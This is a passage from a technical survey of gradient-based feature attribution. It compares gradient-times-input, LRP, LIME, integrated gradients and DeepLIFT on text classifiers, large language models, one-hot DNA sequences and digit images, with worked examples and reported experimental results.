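LIME's main disadvantages are its heavy computation and its randomness. It has to run the classifier thousands of times, while gradient-times-input needs one gradient. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives less weight to copies far from the original input. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) finds that sampling makes LIME's explanations statistically uncertain. The explanations also varied between runs in the Drebin+ tests.

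### From counts to embeddings

Neural networks for text usually represent each token (a word or part of a word) by an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training gives words with related meanings similar embeddings. Arras and colleagues also trained networks on 300-dimensional embeddings and found that these networks could use words that never occurred in the training posts. The network treated "weightlessness" as evidence for the topic of space because the word's embedding resembled those of words in the training posts, while the bag-of-words classifier ignored it.

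With word embeddings, the input consists only of the embeddings of the document's own tokens. Words that do not occur in the document have no entries, so the raw gradient cannot rank them, and the main reason for multiplying by the input no longer applies.

An analyst still has to reduce the hundreds of derivatives for each token to a single number. One option is the norm of g, the gradient with respect to the token's embedding e. The norm is the square root of the sum of g's squared entries, and it measures how sensitive the score is to the token. It is never negative, so it cannot show whether the token raised or lowered the score. The other option is the dot product g·e, which multiplies g by e entry by entry and adds up the results. This is the form that gradient-times-input takes for embeddings, and it can be positive or negative.

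The dot product estimates how much the score would fall if the token's embedding were replaced with zeros. In a bag of words, a zero means the word is absent, and the vector left after removing a word still describes a real document. But a zero embedding is another point in the embedding space and usually belongs to no token. Arras and colleagues subtract the training data's mean from their embeddings, so for their networks a zero vector is closer to an average word than to a missing one.

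The position of zero can even be arbitrary. Suppose that someone adds 1 to the first entry of every embedding and changes the network so that it subtracts the 1 again before doing anything else. Every score and every gradient stays the same, but the dot products change:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm of gradient | Dot product | Dot product after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gorgeous | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | 2.24 | 0 | 2 |
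| slow | (2, 0) | (−1, 0.5) | 1.12 | −2 | −3 |
| film | (0, 1) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The gradient for "gorgeous" has the largest norm, but its dot product with the word's embedding is zero because the two vectors are perpendicular. After the shift, the dot product for "gorgeous" is larger than the one for "film", although the network behaves exactly as before. The gradient norms do not change.

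Comparing a token with another real token avoids the problem. The estimated effect of replacing a token with embedding e by one with embedding e′ is g·(e′ − e), and the shift cancels in the difference. Replacing "gorgeous" with "film" should lower the score by 1 under either version of the embeddings. But this estimate applies only to a particular replacement, and the analyst has to choose the new token.

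### Deleting words from newsgroup posts

Arras and colleagues compared two ways of explaining their embedding networks, sensitivity and LRP. Sensitivity is the sum of the squared derivatives for each word, or the squared norm of the gradient. Their version of LRP also distributes the networks' intercepts. The three networks processed one, two or three consecutive words at a time and were all about 80 percent accurate, like the bag-of-words classifier.

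A deletion test measured how accuracy changed as up to 50 words were deleted from each of 4,963 test posts of at least 100 words, by setting the words' embeddings to zero. Among posts that the networks had classified correctly, accuracy fell fastest when the words with the highest LRP relevance were deleted. Among misclassified posts, the test started with the words that had the lowest relevance for the true topic. LRP gives negative values to words that count against a topic, and deleting these raised accuracy the most. Sensitivity has no negative values, so its lowest-ranked words mostly had no effect, and deleting them helped less than deleting words at random.

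These results show that signed relevance scores are useful, but the test also favors LRP for another reason. It deletes a word by setting its embedding to zero, and the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, which is closely related to LRP, estimates the effect of that change. LRP's advantage might have been smaller if the test had replaced words with other words.

A second comparison found a small difference between LRP and sensitivity weights. Arras and colleagues summarised each post by adding up its word embeddings, weighted by relevance, and tested how well a nearest-neighbour classifier could recognise the topic from the summary. For the most accurate network, the classifier's accuracy was 78.5 percent with LRP weights, 77.7 percent with sensitivity weights and 68.2 percent with TFIDF weights.

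They repeated this for the bag-of-words classifier, where the summary is the vector of relevances. For both methods, they set the relevance of words missing from the post to zero. LRP then reached 79.8 percent and sensitivity 78.4 percent, so including the sign and the word's own value improved the result by only 1.4 percentage points.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, avoided deletion tests by training classifiers to rely on words that the researchers had chosen. They took two collections of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. To each, they added modified examples that made it 20 percent larger. The modified examples contained new tokens that determined the label, in one of three ways:

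- **Single token:** the presence of one special token decides the label.
- **Token in context:** a special token decides the label only if a second one is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two special tokens are present, and their order decides the label.

The classifiers were at least 99.7 percent accurate on test examples that all contained the shortcut. Classifiers trained on the original data got only 50 percent of these examples right, so no other words could have indicated the correct label. A good explanation should therefore rank the special tokens first.

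Bastings and colleagues tested an LSTM, a network that processes text one token at a time, and BERT, a larger network that processes all tokens together and was first trained to predict hidden words. The table gives the share of the shortcut's tokens that each method ranked at the top, averaged over the three collections. For the two-token shortcuts, 50 percent can mean that the method reliably found one of the two tokens.

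| Classifier and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, gradient-times-input | 100% | 60% | 87% |
| LSTM, norm of gradient | 77% | 51% | 53% |
| LSTM, LIME | 100% | 78% | 77% |
| BERT, gradient-times-input | 43% | 45% | 43% |
| BERT, norm of gradient | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| BERT, LIME | 99% | 75% | 75% |

The best method depends on the classifier. Gradient-times-input did better than the norm on the LSTM but far worse on BERT. A method that is perfect on single tokens can also fail on pairs. On the longer film reviews, gradient-times-input on the LSTM scored 100 percent for single tokens but only 35 percent for tokens in context.

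Ranking tokens by signed score can make errors worse. In one review that Bastings and colleagues show, "eastwood" ranks highest by the norm but lowest by gradient-times-input and LIME. They ranked scores from most positive to most negative, so a shortcut token with a large negative dot product went to the bottom. Melis and colleagues avoided this in their malware study by ranking absolute values.

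Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its residual connections carry information past each layer unchanged. This could explain why the norm works well, but not why the dot product fails, since both use the same gradient. The results for integrated gradients suggest that the zero reference is part of the problem. With a zero reference, integrated gradients scored the same as gradient-times-input on BERT in all nine settings. Changing the reference to the embedding of the token that BERT uses for hidden words raised the average on single tokens from 43 to 80 percent. But the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short texts, gave only 48 percent, so using a real token as the reference is not enough.

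BERT's architecture may also contribute. It normalises each token's vector before the first layer, which removes differences in length, much like scaling a word-count vector to length 1. If the embedding being explained is the direct input to this step, making it 10 percent longer or shorter does not change the score. The dot product measures the effect of such changes, so it would be close to zero for every token, even the important ones.

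### Tests on large language models

Large language models predict the next token of a text and can classify text by completing a prompt with a label. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared explanations for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct on three classification and two text generation data sets. They randomly set token embeddings to zero, with a higher probability for tokens with higher explanation scores, and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

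Earlier versions of this test did not control how many tokens an explanation selected. On film reviews, random scores selected about 80 words while gradient-times-input selected only 19, so random scores could do well just by selecting more words. Huang and Chan adjusted the scores so that every method selected the same number of tokens on average.

With this correction, gradient-times-input averaged 0.878 for one model and 0.493 for the other when the test removed high-scoring tokens. The raw gradient averaged 0.878 and 0.490, and random scores averaged 0.779 and 0.499. Gradient-times-input did worse than random scores in four of the ten combinations of model and data set. When the test kept the high-scoring tokens and removed the others, gradient-times-input beat random scores in all ten. Multiplying by the input made almost no difference in either test. The results for the raw gradient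 and gradient-times-input were within 0.013 of each other in 19 of 20 comparisons.

The test replaces tokens with zero embeddings, which should have favoured gradient-times-input, but it requires scores between 0 and 1 and so cannot use their sign. Some results also cast doubt on whether a zero embedding can stand in for a missing token. Huang and Chan divide the change in the prediction by the change from setting all embeddings to zero. For one model on a set of yes/no questions, this ratio was about 1.9 for random scores and 2.2 for gradient-times-input. Removing some of the tokens changed the prediction about twice as much as removing all of them, which is hard to explain if a zero embedding only removes information.

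In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20 percent of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, deleted the others, and compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. They tested seven language models on four English data sets, using explanations based on gradients and on attention (the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens). In 18 of 56 settings, the explanation beat fewer than half of the random selections, and 14 of these 18 used gradients. Gradient explanations often ranked words like "a" at the start of a sentence above the words that expressed an opinion.

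In half of the 28 gradient settings, the explanation beat fewer than 50 percent of random selections, though some of these were close, at 48.7 or 49.6 percent. It did very well in others, beating 97.2 percent for Llama 3.1 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Basu and Chakraborty call the method "gradient", which could mean the gradient's norm or its product with the input, so their results are better evidence about gradients in general than about multiplying by the input.

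They also found that the result can depend on how the test removes tokens. For Llama 3.2 on the same task, attention beat 86.4 percent of random selections when they deleted the other tokens, but only 42.6 percent when they replaced them with words from other examples. The gradient explanation's score hardly changed, from 83.7 to 83.4 percent.

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) used gradients to rank whole steps in a model's written solutions to mathematical problems. Starting with the lowest-ranked steps, they removed as many as they could while the model still reached the right answer, so a better ranking leaves fewer steps. For a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, 27.8 percent of the steps remained when ranked by gradient norm, 29.2 percent by gradient-times-input, 26.1 percent by integrated gradients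 and 30.0 percent in random order. These differences are too small to rank the methods reliably, because the results varied by about 14 percentage points between problems and only 121 problems qualified for the test.

Where the gradient is zero, its norm and its product with the input are also zero, so neither can show which features are relevant. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) therefore adds second derivatives to explanations of language models, as Baehrens and colleagues did for class probabilities.

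### Teaching a model what a missing token looks like

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. Its scores must predict the effects of specified changes to the input, and the model must be able to handle those changes. If the change masks a token, the model must have been trained on masked text. Gradient methods fail the first condition because they measure only tiny changes. Methods that remove tokens fail the second if the altered text is unlike anything in the training data.

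Other results support the second condition. When Bastings and colleagues used LIME on BERT, replacing words with the unknown-word token usually worked better than replacing them with the mask token. They think this is because training on the classification task had included the unknown-word token but not the mask token. Basu and Chakraborty tried similar replacements on GPT-2, which was not trained on masked text. The gradient explanation beat 52.8 percent of random selections when they deleted tokens, but only about 22 percent when they replaced them with an unknown or padding token.

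A model can also learn to treat zero as missing. In *Small Language Models for Tabular Data*, Badger (2022) converted table rows into sequences of characters and gave each character a one-hot code without an embedding. He tried representing missing characters with either a special symbol or a row of zeros, and the models performed about equally well. In a model trained with the zeros, a zero row means that a character is missing, so gradient-times-input measures contributions against an input the model has learned to handle. The gradient may still predict poorly how much the output changes when a character's row is set to zero. Badger therefore averaged the absolute value of gradient-times-input with the measured effect of replacing the characters.

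## DNA sequences: one-hot letters, saturation and gradient noise

DNA classifiers usually take the four letters A, C, G and T as one-hot codes, without an embedding. A zero therefore means that a letter is absent, much as it did for Android permissions. But while an app can lack a permission, every position in a DNA sequence has exactly one letter, so a letter can only be replaced, not removed. This means the all-zeros input against which gradient-times-input measures contributions is not a DNA sequence.

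Biologists use these classifiers to study how cells regulate genes. Regulatory proteins bind to short DNA patterns, or motifs, such as GATAA. A neural network can learn from experimental data to predict whether a protein will bind to a stretch of DNA. An explanation of its prediction should mark the letters of the motif.

### Four entries for each position

A sequence of L letters becomes a table with L rows and four columns. With the columns in the order A, C, G, T, the letter G is the row (0, 0, 1, 0). The table for a sequence of 200 letters has 800 entries, of which 200 are 1. It is much less sparse than a Drebin vector, but three quarters of the entries in the raw gradient still belong to letters that are absent at their position in the sequence.

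Multiplying by the input leaves one number per position, the derivative for the letter that is present. The other three derivatives help estimate the effects of changing that letter. The estimated effect of replacing G with A at some position is the derivative for A minus the derivative for G, so one gradient is enough to estimate the effects of all 600 possible one-letter changes. Measuring these effects directly, which is called in silico mutagenesis, takes one run of the network for each change, or 3L runs. *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture* treats this procedure as the gold standard that gradients can only approximate.

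### The product as an estimate of setting the input to zero

An early statement of gradient-times-input comes from Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*. They noticed that multiplying the gradient by the input greatly improved explanations of image classifiers, and they interpreted the product with the first-order Taylor approximation. Setting the whole input to zero is the change h = −x, which gives

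f(0) ≈ f(x) − (v₁ + … + v_d).

The products therefore add up to an estimate of f(x) − f(0), and each vᵢ is one feature's share. Shrikumar and colleagues used the product as a stronger comparison than the raw gradient for DeepLIFT, their own method, which avoids derivatives where they are misleading. They did not recommend the product as the best available explanation.

### Why layer-wise relevance propagation gives the same result

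Shrikumar and colleagues also proved that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) reduces to gradient-times-input in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Unit j adds its weighted inputs and a constant bias to get zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ. Its output aⱼ is zⱼ if zⱼ is positive and 0 otherwise.

LRP starts by giving the output unit a relevance equal to the score. Each unit then passes its relevance Rⱼ down to the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each of them added to zⱼ:

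Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ.

In a network with one hidden layer and an output unit k, the output's relevance is its own activation aₖ, so hidden unit j receives (aⱼwⱼₖ / aₖ) · aₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ. From this, input i receives (aᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) · aⱼwⱼₖ = aᵢwᵢⱼwⱼₖ, because the hidden unit's activation cancels. Summing over all active hidden units gives aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼwⱼₖ, and that sum is the derivative of the score with respect to input i. An inactive unit has zero relevance and zero derivative, so it contributes nothing under either method. The same cancellation occurs in every further layer.

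A small network shows the agreement in numbers. Let both inputs be 1, let the hidden units be

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2 and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂) = 0,

and let the score be 3h₁ + h₂ = 6. LRP gives all 6 units of relevance to h₁. The three terms inside h₁ are 2, 1 and −1, so x₁ receives 6, x₂ receives 3 and the bias receives −3. The derivatives of the score are 3 · 2 = 6 for x₁ and 3 · 1 = 3 for x₂, and multiplying them by inputs of 1 gives the same values.

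The result holds only if the denominator zⱼ includes the bias, and some versions of LRP treat biases differently. It also depends on the type of unit. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP in general equals the input times a modified gradient, which replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are both 1 when the unit is active and both 0 when it is not. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so the ratio becomes enormous near that point. In their experiments with sigmoid units, LRP concentrated relevance on a few features and did not produce meaningful explanations.

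### When the relevances add up to the score

In the small network, the products for the two inputs add up to 9, but the score is 6. The bias contributes the other −3. The total also differs from f(x) − f(0), which is 6 because the score at (0, 0) is 0.

The products do add up to the score if the classifier is linear with no intercept, or if it is a ReLU network with no biases. Doubling the input of such a network doubles every activation, and more generally f(cx) = c·f(x) for any positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives

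x₁·∂f/∂x₁ + … + x_d·∂f/∂x_d = f(x).

The same property makes gradient-times-input equal to integrated gradients with an all-zeros reference. If f(cx) = c·f(x), the gradient is the same at every point on the line between zero and x, so averaging it along that line changes nothing. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) extends this to functions for which f(cx) = cᵏ·f(x), with k of at least 1, where integrated gradients equals gradient-times-input divided by k. For example, x₁x₂ has k = 2, so gradient-times-input assigns the full value x₁x₂ to each input, while integrated gradients assigns half to each. Dividing each relevance vector by its l1 norm removes this difference. For networks of this kind, a single gradient computation is enough to get integrated gradients.

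A correct total does not guarantee that the individual contributions are right. Ancona and colleagues considered a stricter requirement, that the contributions of any group of features must add up to the change in the score when the group is set to zero. They proved that gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT meet it for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, since one number per feature cannot describe how features interact.

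### A classifier that needs two patterns

DNA classifiers often depend on such interactions, because many genes respond only when several proteins bind together. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this in 2016 with artificial sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained both GATA and CAGATG, while negative sequences contained only one of the two patterns, once or twice. All other letters were random.

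The classifier was a convolutional network that slid 20 pattern detectors, each 15 letters wide, along the sequence and kept only each detector's strongest response in every stretch of 50 positions. Its area under the curve was 0.907. Most of its errors occurred where one of the patterns had arisen by chance in the random letters. This must happen often with GATA, since a given run of four letters appears in about half of random sequences of this length, compared with about 5 percent for a run of six.

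For a correctly classified positive sequence, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both the CAGATG and GATA patterns, while gradient-times-input marked only CAGATG. The network needs GATA to recognise the positive class, so a good explanation should include it. This single plotted example does not show how often gradient-times-input misses a pattern. DeepLIFT also used adjusted first-layer weights, which remove a separate source of error that affects one-hot inputs.

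### Saturation

Shrikumar and colleagues blame such failures on saturation, in which the score stops responding to a feature that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with a function of one variable,

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, so gradient-times-input is also 0, although x is the only input and so accounts for the entire score.

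Integrated gradients avoids this, as it did for the capped motif detectors. The derivative is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in x, 2, gives a contribution of 1. The contributions from integrated gradients always add up to the input's score minus the reference input's score.

DeepLIFT compares only the two ends of the path. It runs the network on the reference input and records the activation of every unit. It then replaces the derivative of each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. In the example, the output rises by 1 while x rises by 2, so the ratio is 0.5 and the contribution is again 0.5 · 2 = 1. In a larger network, DeepLIFT combines these ratios across layers as the chain rule combines derivatives, in one backward pass.

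If x is the number of copies of GATA in a sequence, two copies are redundant, like the two suspicious calls in the earlier malware example. The zero derivative is correct for removing one copy but misleading for removing both. In silico mutagenesis also misses the effect of removing both, because it changes one letter at a time. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in their second DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, that methods based on altering the input can underestimate saturated features just as gradients do.

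The sigmoid that converts a score into a probability can also saturate. As with the mutagenicity classifier, this shrinks all derivatives by the same factor, so it affects the relevance vector only if the derivatives become too small to compute. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid the problem by explaining the sigmoid's input. Saturation inside the network is more harmful because it can remove one motif from the explanation while leaving another.

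### When two patterns limit each other

A classifier that requires two patterns can have a derivative of zero for one of them even though removing that pattern would change the decision. Suppose the score is min(a, b), where a is the strength of the GATA match and b is the strength of the CAGATG match. If a = 3 and b = 1, a slight change in a doesn't affect the score, but deleting GATA lowers the score from 1 to 0.

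| Method | GATA (a = 3) | CAGATG (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fall in the score if the pattern is deleted | 1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients does not help here, because b is smaller than a along the whole path from (0, 0) to (3, 1). The version of DeepLIFT described above uses the Rescale rule. Shrikumar and colleagues added the RevealCancel rule in 2017 to handle such cases. It separates each unit's positive and negative inputs and measures each group's effect twice, once with the other group at its reference value and once at its actual value. The group's contribution is the average of the two.

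A ReLU network can compute the minimum as a − ReLU(a − b), so here the positive input to the ReLU is 3 and the negative input is −1. Adding the positive input raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3 if the negative input is missing and from 0 to 2 if it is present, for an average of 2.5. GATA's contribution to the score is therefore 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. Adding the negative input lowers the ReLU's output by 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5, which becomes CAGATG's contribution.

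Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Crediting only b identifies the pattern that currently limits the score, but an explanation that omits GATA is wrong for a biologist who wants to know which motifs the classifier requires.

The 2017 paper tested the methods on a larger simulation with motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences had both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. One network learned to detect GATA1, to detect TAL1 and to detect whether both were present. On the last task, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule all sometimes gave a clear TAL1 motif a total score of zero or less, but DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule never did.

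### Units that have only just switched on

The same simulation revealed another weakness of gradient-times-input, which can jump from 0 to a large value while a unit's output barely changes. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x − 10), so its output is 0 until x exceeds 10. Just below that threshold, the output and the product are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but the derivative is 1, so the product is 10.1, with −10 assigned to the bias. DeepLIFT gives x a contribution of 0.1.

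In the TAL1 experiment, relevance rose suddenly once a stretch of DNA resembled the motif closely enough, and then differed little between moderate and excellent matches. Weak matches could get far too much relevance, as did CAGTTG, which had appeared by chance and differs from CAGATG in one letter.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can explain two networks differently even when they compute the same function, because the chain rule does not generally hold for ratios of finite changes. The same objection applies to LRP, but not to gradients or integrated gradients. However, integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient computations per input, according to their paper. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule usually came very close to integrated gradients with far less computation, except in networks that multiply activations together.

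### Gradients that point away from all possible sequences

The four entries at a position always add up to 1. The sets of four non-negative numbers that add up to 1 form a simplex, in this case a tetrahedron with one letter at each corner. Training and test sequences lie only on this simplex, so the data do not determine what the network computes anywhere else.

This makes part of the gradient arbitrary. Suppose someone picks a position and adds 5·(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) to the classifier's score. The added term is zero for every possible sequence, so the predictions stay the same. But all four derivatives at that position rise by 5, and so does the value that gradient-times-input assigns to the letter present. The x₁² in the first toy detector caused the same kind of problem.

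Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, propose removing this part of the gradient. Let g = (g_A, g_C, g_G, g_T) be the four derivatives at one position. The direction perpendicular to the simplex is n = ½(1, 1, 1, 1), which has length 1. The component of g in this direction is

(g·n)n = ¼(g_A + g_C + g_G + g_T)·(1, 1, 1, 1) = μ(1, 1, 1, 1),

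where μ is the mean of the four derivatives. Subtracting it leaves the corrected gradient, g − μ(1, 1, 1, 1). The whole correction amounts to subtracting the mean at each position, and it works the same way for RNA and, with 20 amino acids instead of four letters, for proteins.

The 2016 DeepLIFT experiment used an early version of this idea. At each position of a pattern detector, Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted the mean of the four first-layer weights from each weight and added it to the detector's bias. This leaves every prediction unchanged because exactly one of the four input entries at each position is 1 and the rest are 0. The sequence enters the network only through these weights, so the gradient of the adjusted network is the corrected gradient.

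### Correct first, then multiply

The arbitrary component has the same value in all four entries, so multiplying by the input, which discards the three absent letters, still leaves it in the entry for the letter that is present. The table shows two positions. The arbitrary component is −0.5 at the first, a G inside a motif, and +0.5 at the second, an A in the random background.

| | G in a motif | A in the background |
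|---|---|---|
| Gradient for A, C, G, T | −0.7, −0.7, 0.1, −0.7 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mean of the four | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Corrected gradient | −0.2, −0.2, 0.6, −0.2 | 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 |
| Product without correction | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Product after correction | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Without the correction, the background letter gets 86 percent of the relevance and the motif letter 14 percent. The correction reverses these shares. It requires the derivatives of the absent letters, because the G's value of 0.1 alone does not show how much of it is noise.

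An analyst must therefore correct the gradient before multiplying. If she multiplies first, the row for the G becomes (0, 0, 0.1, 0), and subtracting its mean of 0.025 leaves the G with 0.075. The background A drops from 0.6 to 0.45 in the same way. Every present letter loses a quarter of its value, so the relevance shares of the present letters remain at 14 and 86 percent. This mistake is easy to miss because the code runs without errors and the numbers change.

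The corrected value also has a more sensible meaning than the original, because it estimates the effect of replacing a letter with a random one instead of deleting it. Replacing the G with any other letter changes the score by an estimated −0.7 − 0.1 = −0.8. A random letter has a one in four chance of being G again, so the average fall is ¾ · 0.8 = 0.6. Estimates for particular replacements need no correction, because the arbitrary component cancels when one derivative is subtracted from another.

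A suitable reference input has the same effect as the correction. If the reference is ¼ in all four entries, multiplying the gradient by the input minus the reference and summing the four results gives the present letter's derivative minus the mean. In their 2017 simulation, Shrikumar and colleagues used the letters' background frequencies (0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3) as the reference for both gradient-times-input and DeepLIFT. The arbitrary component cancels here too, because the frequencies add up to 1. Gradient-times-input still missed some TAL1 motifs, so removing this noise does not fix saturation.

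### How much the correction helps

Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs belonging to five regulatory proteins, while negative ones contained motifs from a pool of 100. They trained four convolutional networks, each 50 times from different random starting weights, and compared the explanations with the known positions of the motifs.

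They measured agreement in three ways. One compared the full gradient with the motifs, and the other two multiplied the gradient by the input and then checked whether letters in motifs ranked above the rest. The correction consistently improved all three measures. It also helped with integrated gradients and with two other methods that average gradients over several inputs. Integrated gradients is susceptible to the same noise when its reference is all zeros, because the points between zero and a real sequence lie off the simplex.

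The angle between the gradient and the simplex shows how large the arbitrary component is. It ranges from 0 degrees, where the gradient has no arbitrary component, to 90 degrees, where the gradient is entirely arbitrary. The angle is 55 degrees for the table's motif letter and 82 degrees for the background letter. Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angles at all positions, and the last column below gives the share expected if gradients pointed in random directions in four dimensions.

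| Angle greater than | Share of positions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 20–40% | 39% |
| 45° | 10–20% | 18% |
| 60° | 5–15% | 6% |

At the upper end of each range, the gradients are no better aligned with the simplex than random directions are, and very large angles are more common than chance would produce. Majdandzic and colleagues' conclusion that the learned functions mostly align with the simplex therefore looks too optimistic.

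Results on real data are harder to judge because nobody knows the correct explanation. As a substitute for it in experiments that record where proteins bind to DNA, the researchers used the average gradient of 50 slightly different networks. Correcting a single network's gradient brought it closer to this average, especially where the angle was large. Because averaging over many networks cancels random components, this confirms that the removed part varies between training runs, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining part reflects biology. Some published examples of cleaner motifs also come from sequences the researchers selected for large angles and convincing results.

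They acknowledge that the change is often subtle, since many large angles occur at positions with little relevance. The change is largest where all four derivatives have the same sign. They rarely saw the correction make an explanation look worse, and recommend always applying it. In silico mutagenesis does not need the correction because it runs the network only on real sequences.

### Letters that never occur at a position

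The advice to correct every gradient assumes that all four letters occur at every position. *Representable but Unlearned* (Khodagholi and Yousefi, 2026) describes a data set where they do not. It contains 30,483 nine-letter RNA sequences from an experiment on splicing, the step in which cells cut RNA and join the pieces. The fourth letter is always G, and the fifth is always C or U (which RNA has in place of T), so five of the 36 possible combinations of letter and position never occur.

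Suppose a network's score includes the term θx_A at the fourth position. No sequence in the data has an A there, so the term is always zero and the data cannot determine θ. The gradient at this position is (θ, 0, 0, 0) for A, C, G and U. Subtracting the mean gives θ(¾, −¼, −¼, −¼), which still depends entirely on the arbitrary θ. This is because subtracting the mean removes only the component that points off the simplex, and directions towards letters that never occur lie within the simplex.

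The correction even makes gradient-times-input worse in this example. Without it, the G that is present gets a relevance of zero, which is right because the term never affects the score of any sequence in the data. After the correction, the G gets −θ/4. If the term were in x_G instead of x_A, the uncorrected product would be misleading, because a letter that never varies acts like part of the intercept.

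Both errors disappear if the analyst subtracts the mean derivative over only the letters that occur at the position. At the fifth position, this is the mean of the derivatives for C and U, so the corrected value of the letter present is half the estimated effect of swapping it for the other. At the fourth position, where only G occurs, the mean is G's own derivative, so G's relevance is exactly zero.

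## Images of digits: blank pixels that matter and the choice of zero

At each position of a DNA sequence, the absence of one letter means the presence of another. A blank pixel in an image of a handwritten digit has no such counterpart, but it can still be the reason for a classifier's decision, since a 2 differs from an 8 mainly in the strokes it lacks. If blank pixels have the value 0, gradient-times-input assigns zero relevance to the pixels where those strokes would be. Researchers have also used digits to show how the raw gradient misleads and how much gradient-times-input depends on which pixel value is set to zero.

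### Twos that lack part of an eight

Baehrens and colleagues trained a support vector machine on 100 scanned twos and eights of 16 × 16 pixels, and it misclassified five of another 100. As with the Iris flowers, they differentiated a Parzen window surrogate, which disagreed with the original classifier on 2 percent of the test digits. The gradient for a two, drawn as an image, shows which changes would make the digit less like a two.

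For several twos, this map showed the strokes that an 8 has and the 2 lacks. Baehrens and colleagues then changed each digit in equal steps along its gradient, and some twos became eights as the missing lines filled in. Other twos also had to lose some ink. The maps for eights mostly marked large parts of the digit for removal, and some eights never turned into twos, probably because they lay deep inside the cluster of eights. The researchers judged the results by eye, so the experiment shows that a gradient can pick out missing strokes, but not how reliably.

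If blank paper has the value 0, multiplying by the input erases every missing stroke from the map. A calculator display shows how much this can lose. It builds digits from seven segments. An 8 lights all of them, and a 2 lights all except the upper left and the lower right. With 1 for a lit segment and 0 for a dark one, the linear score

f(x) = x_UL + x_LR − 1

separates the two digits, where x_UL and x_LR are the upper-left and lower-right segments. An 8 scores 1, a 2 scores −1, and the threshold is 0. For the 8, gradient-times-input gives each of these segments 50 percent of the relevance, which is a perfect explanation. For the 2, every product is zero, because the five lit segments have derivatives of zero and the two dark ones have values of zero. The relevance vector is undefined, and only the intercept accounts for the score. The raw gradient still identifies the two segments that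 matter.

### Pertinent negatives

Doctors often justify a diagnosis by citing symptoms the patient does not have. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example that a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no chills or sputum more likely has flu than pneumonia. The paper calls the missing symptoms pertinent negatives, features that must stay absent for the classification to hold. Pertinent positives are a minimal set of present features that would be enough for the classification by themselves.

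To find a pertinent negative for an image x, they search for a small addition δ that changes the predicted class. The search minimises

c · max(s_own − s_other, −κ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂².

Here s_own is the score of the original class for the altered image x + δ, and s_other is the highest score of any other class. The first term falls until the other class leads by κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and confined to a few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct digits. It reconstructs realistic digits well and unrealistic ones badly, so the last term favours additions that look like handwriting. The constants c, β and γ balance the terms.

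On a digit classifier with 99.4 percent accuracy, the search found that adding a short horizontal line at the top would turn one 3 into a 5, and that adding another line would turn a 4 into a 9. LRP left the black background of the same images neutral.

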